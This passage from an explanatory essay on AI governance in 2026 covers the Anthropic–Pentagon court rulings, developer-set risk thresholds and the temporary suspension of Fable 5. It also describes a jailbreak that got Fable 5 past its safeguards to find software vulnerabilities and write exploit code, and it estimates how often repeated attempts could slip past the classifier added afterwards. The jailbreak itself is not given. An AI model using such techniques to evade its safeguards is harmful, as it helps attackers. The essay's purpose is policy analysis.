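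The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. The government had already argued that the two designations were separate, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

| Question | Northern District of California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference does the statute cover? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
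| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk under it? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Lin read the statute before her as aimed at covert sabotage, and thought that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. Katsas applied a broader definition that covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also thought the statute did not authorise the action.

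The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, because they considered the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning. The Department gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after he refused the term it considered essential.

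Lin pointed out that Anthropic's two limits were as old as its campaigning, and that neither had previously troubled the Department. No one in the government had called the company a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

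Each judge's explanation fits some of the measures better than others. A refusal to accept essential terms is a natural reason to exclude a supplier from military systems, the only measure the D.C. Circuit had to consider. It does not explain why housing regulators had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should be barred from buying it. Those measures look much more like punishment. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, so it is unlikely that one was a reaction to Anthropic's speech and the other only to its contract terms.

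On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, before the court had decided whether to do so, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both courts accepted that the Department need not buy a model whose terms it dislikes. They differed on what else it may do to a company that refuses to change those terms. Neither court had to decide how reliable a model must be before a weapon can fire by itself, or whether agencies should be allowed to analyse purchased records of Americans' lives. They also did not have to decide whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production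 Act.

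## Who decides how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable?

The Pentagon dispute concerned two uses of one company's model. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also creates risks for people who are not party to any contract over its use. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might do damage that its developer never intended. Whoever releases a model has to decide how high a probability of such harms is acceptable. Public bodies have set numerical limits of this kind for nuclear power, but not for AI.

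Who currently decides how much risk is acceptable depends on who measures the danger, who sets the threshold at which it becomes too great, and who can stop a release. Measuring the danger is mostly a technical judgement, but setting the threshold is a political value judgement because people who will never use the model share the risk.

### What the present rules leave to developers

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that explains what dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set threshold. The thresholds usually describe capabilities. For example, a framework might require stronger safeguards once a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether to release the model.

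The risk from an AI model depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people would try to misuse it, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much harm the misuse could do. A capability threshold therefore doesn't by itself set a level of acceptable risk. A company that releases a dangerous model with safeguards has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it rarely says how large it thinks that risk is.

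In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers are expected to define and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk, and to go ahead only if the model meets them. The developer therefore sets the standard for acceptable risk, but the Commission can test the model itself and overrule the developer by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

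California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Elected legislators have decided how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe, but not how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be. A developer that would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident could probably comply, and so could one that would tolerate only 1 in 100,000.

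New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can discover that a company misreported a test or broke its own rules, but would need a standard from somebody else to say that the risk is too high.

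In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, accept outside assessments, and have an independent board committee review their progress. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

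| Arrangement | Who measures the danger? | Who sets the threshold? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer | The developer |
| EU code of practice | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer | The developer or the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer |
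| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| White House Accord | The developer, with an outside auditor | The developer | The developer |

No public body sets the level of acceptable risk in any of these arrangements. The closest the United States has to a public threshold is in the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that Trump signed on 2 June. It told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems, to decide how strong a model's hacking abilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA would base this on classified tests. But the threshold only identifies models that the government would like to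 examine, for up to 30 days, before the developer shares them with other trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

### Anthropic judges its own progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, progress could become too fast for safety testing and governments to keep up with. The company must treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up.

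In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reviewed the report and concluded that it understated how much research was accelerating. METR had unusually good evidence, because Anthropic had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

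METR published this estimate on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Acting on a forecast is sensible here, since proof might come too late. But it also gives the company more discretion. Two honest forecasters could disagree about whether the same trend will continue, and Anthropic chooses which forecast to act on. It isn't obvious which way its interests would bias that choice. A company that admits it has reached a safety threshold may have to adopt expensive safeguards, but investors may also like to hear that progress is speeding up.

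Anthropic let outsiders examine its work and publish a criticism that it could not veto, which many companies would not do. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but does not prove it. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but people outside the two organisations have to take the most important part of the assessment on trust.

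METR could correct Anthropic's measurement, but it is unelected, like Anthropic, and could not tell the company what rate of progress the public should tolerate. More outside evaluators would make firms' technical judgements more reliable, but firms would still make the value judgement.

### Two weeks without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, for general use, had much stronger safeguards against helping hackers. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

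Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

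If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was well placed to make this technical judgement, although it was also defending its own product. The company reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

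The government made the value judgement that even this risk was too great, at least for now. Since it did not explain its decision, outsiders cannot tell whether officials doubted Anthropic's tests or accepted them and wanted more caution with such a capable model. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases. That may be true, but an elected government could knowingly choose to halt them.

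Anthropic's conduct fits the deference thesis well. It obeyed the order while publicly disagreeing with it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Refusing a request is consistent with later obeying a legal order. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

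Officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time.

Whether 99 percent is enough depends on what gets through. If exactly 1 percent of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once:

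> 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Anthropic said that the answers that slip through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also monitors for patterns of misuse. So the real danger could be far smaller than this calculation suggests. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company and officials decided out of public view how many of those to block in order to stop one dangerous request, and the controls ended without either of them stating what level of risk would have justified keeping them.

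*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. No published rule explains why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order.

### A reported pause in code-breaking research

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and medical records by making them unreadable without a secret key. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026, AI made much faster progress on some of these problems than its developers had expected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about this. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

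According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. The *New York Times* had reported a similar request to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. The NSA disputed such reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

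On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet, but not in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

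The companies made the technical judgement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and the NSA has the expertise to check it. But calling a threat "immediate" also implies a view about how long people need protection. A weakness that attackers could exploit in five years is not an immediate threat to today's bank transfers, but it could be serious for a medical record that someone copies now and decrypts later.

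Whether to continue the research is a value judgement that depends on a difficult forecast. Finding a weakness first gives defenders time to replace the encryption, but it also creates knowledge that someone could steal. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued against slowing down because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause mostly delays the defenders if other researchers will find the same weaknesses within months, but it looks much better if that would take them ten years.

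If the reports of a request are right, unelected officials made this value judgement in secret, and voters could not have held anyone responsible. If the NSA's denial is right, the companies decided for themselves. Neither is a good way to make a decision that affects everyone who uses a bank. The government did warn the public, though, and VandeHei reported that the NSA's warning about encryption came sooner than the companies expected and was followed by specific guidance. He thought the two sides had handled the problem well.

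VandeHei also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is true, American officials already stop some releases, using a power that is not in any of the public laws and pledges that developers have to follow.

### Why companies' separate thresholds are not enough

The arguments for leaving value judgements to elected officials are unusually strong for risks like these, because people cannot avoid the danger by choosing a different chatbot.

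A further argument is that nobody is responsible for the total risk. Suppose ten companies each have one frontier model in use, and each accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people. (The figures are invented.) If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is

> 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent, and over ten years it is almost 10 percent. Each company may sincerely think that its own share is acceptable, but none of them has considered whether the total is. If one company becomes a hundred times stricter and the others do not, the yearly total falls only from about 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The strict company would bear the whole cost of its caution and the public would hardly notice the difference. Only someone with authority over all ten can limit the total.

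Public thresholds would also make values laundering harder. This means passing off a value choice as a technical result, and it need not be deliberate. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

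Experts can estimate all four criteria, but the estimates don't determine how much each should count, or what score should lead a company to withdraw a model. For example, one jailbreak might greatly help a few skilled hackers, while another slightly helps thousands of amateurs. Which of them counts as "severe" depends partly on which harms people most want to avoid. If a company announces only that a jailbreak was "low severity", readers will probably not realise that the rating includes a value judgement.

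Anthropic openly acknowledged this in a draft of the scale and invited debate on "how and where these lines should be drawn". Governments can also present value judgements as technical findings. When the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered", the result looks like a fact about the models, but it also depends on a judgement about how much hacking ability should concern the government.

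### Can officials set a threshold they do not understand?

The usual objection is that officials know too little about AI. Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" frontier models. VandeHei thought the NSA was the only federal agency capable of testing the best models for weaknesses.

Legislatures and courts have had this problem with other technologies for more than a century. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo calls it the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to regulate complicated things, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for anyone else to tell whether it is serving the public. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) begins its history of the problem with the commission that Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. The danger is that overseers give up. During deliberations over a technical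 dispute about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

American administrative law, the rules that govern agencies, offers some ways to oversee people who know more than their overseers. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) describes several. The paper is about when to let AI systems help govern AI, but AI firms are hard to oversee for the same two reasons as expert agencies. They know more than the officials overseeing them and may have different aims.

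1. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts expect it to be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.
2. The agency has to consider the evidence and explain its decision.
3. It must give the reasons it really acted on, not better ones that it thought of later.
4. It has to notify the people affected and consider their comments.

Caputo suggests that experts or AI systems could do the research for a risk threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects it. That person would need to understand what the threshold means for the public, but not how every test works. A judge who cannot design a safety test, for example, can still notice that a company ignored half of its results or changed a threshold just after a model crossed it.

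However, asking officials only for a single number for acceptable risk would be a mistake. If a legislature limited the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 per model per year, confirming directly that models met the limit would take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe, added up across comparable models, according to the rule of three. Companies would have to estimate the risk indirectly, and a company that wanted to release a model could choose favourable assumptions. A legislature could instead decide which capabilities a developer may not release without specified safeguards, and who has to prove that the safeguards work. Those decisions are also value judgements, and compliance with them is easier to check.

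### Slow rules and fast models

Public rules take time to make. Caputo cites a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction. If METR is right about the pace at Anthropic, three years now bring about as much progress as six did at the earlier rate. A test for dangerous capabilities could be useless by the time it became law. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological change had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

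This is a good objection to writing the details of tests into a statute, but a weaker one to using the statute to decide how cautious to be, since people's views about how much danger to accept for the sake of better software may change more slowly than the software. A legislature could fix the standard and let an agency revise the tests. The June controls also show that a government can act within days when it wants to, although in that case it had no public standard to apply.

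Caputo hopes that AI itself will help courts and legislators search enormous technical records and find the assumptions a decision depends on. That could make careful oversight faster. But the overseers would often be using models made by the companies they oversee, so someone would have to check those models first.

### When the government is an interested party

Governments have their own reasons for wanting a model released, delayed or changed. The NSA has to protect American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, which is easier with a secret weakness in encryption. The administration that restricted Fable 5 in June had ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could get in the way of the share sale Anthropic was preparing. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is now a vice chair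 of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies. None of this shows that officials acted in bad faith, but a company in Anthropic's position may give in to a demand with no legal basis.

The risk of favouritism is greatest when officials can act case by case without giving reasons. A statute would greatly reduce that risk if it applied the same threshold to every developer, required written reasons for blocking a release and allowed a quick appeal to a court. Some details would have to stay secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a judge with a security clearance could still read them.

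The companies say they want something like this. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. In the Associated Press's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026), Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that safety frameworks should be "developed through democratic institutions" and informed by technical expertise. The companies risk little by saying so while Congress is at an impasse and the president opposes legislation, as Duball reported in September. Supporting a particular bill with a threshold stricter than their own would be better evidence of their sincerity.

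### Asking people which risks they would accept

To set a threshold, officials would need some idea of how much risk the public would tolerate. Most surveys measure only how risky people think AI is. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 488 Germans about two specific uses: a chatbot that gives legal advice and an AI system that proposes how to settle a dispute. Respondents described a wide variety of expected risks and benefits, and made fairly complex trade-offs between them when explaining how they decided whether the risk was acceptable.

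This is some evidence against the view that the subject is too difficult for ordinary people. Kieslich and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks, which is a reason not to ask only experts. But opinions about legal chatbots are weak evidence of what chance of a catastrophe people would accept. Their answers might also depend heavily on how the question is worded, just as people's choices change when researchers describe the same gamble in terms of lives saved or deaths.

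An earlier German study that Kieslich and colleagues discuss covered 71 uses of AI and found that people's trade-offs between risk and benefit depended on the use. Respondents thought letting AI decide legal cases was very risky and not very beneficial. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between uses, with stricter duties for AI that helps settle disputes than for AI that gives people legal information. Legislators can draw such lines fairly easily when they regulate how people use AI, but this is harder when a developer releases a general-purpose model, because the same model can explain a contract, propose a settlement and look for weaknesses in a bank's software.
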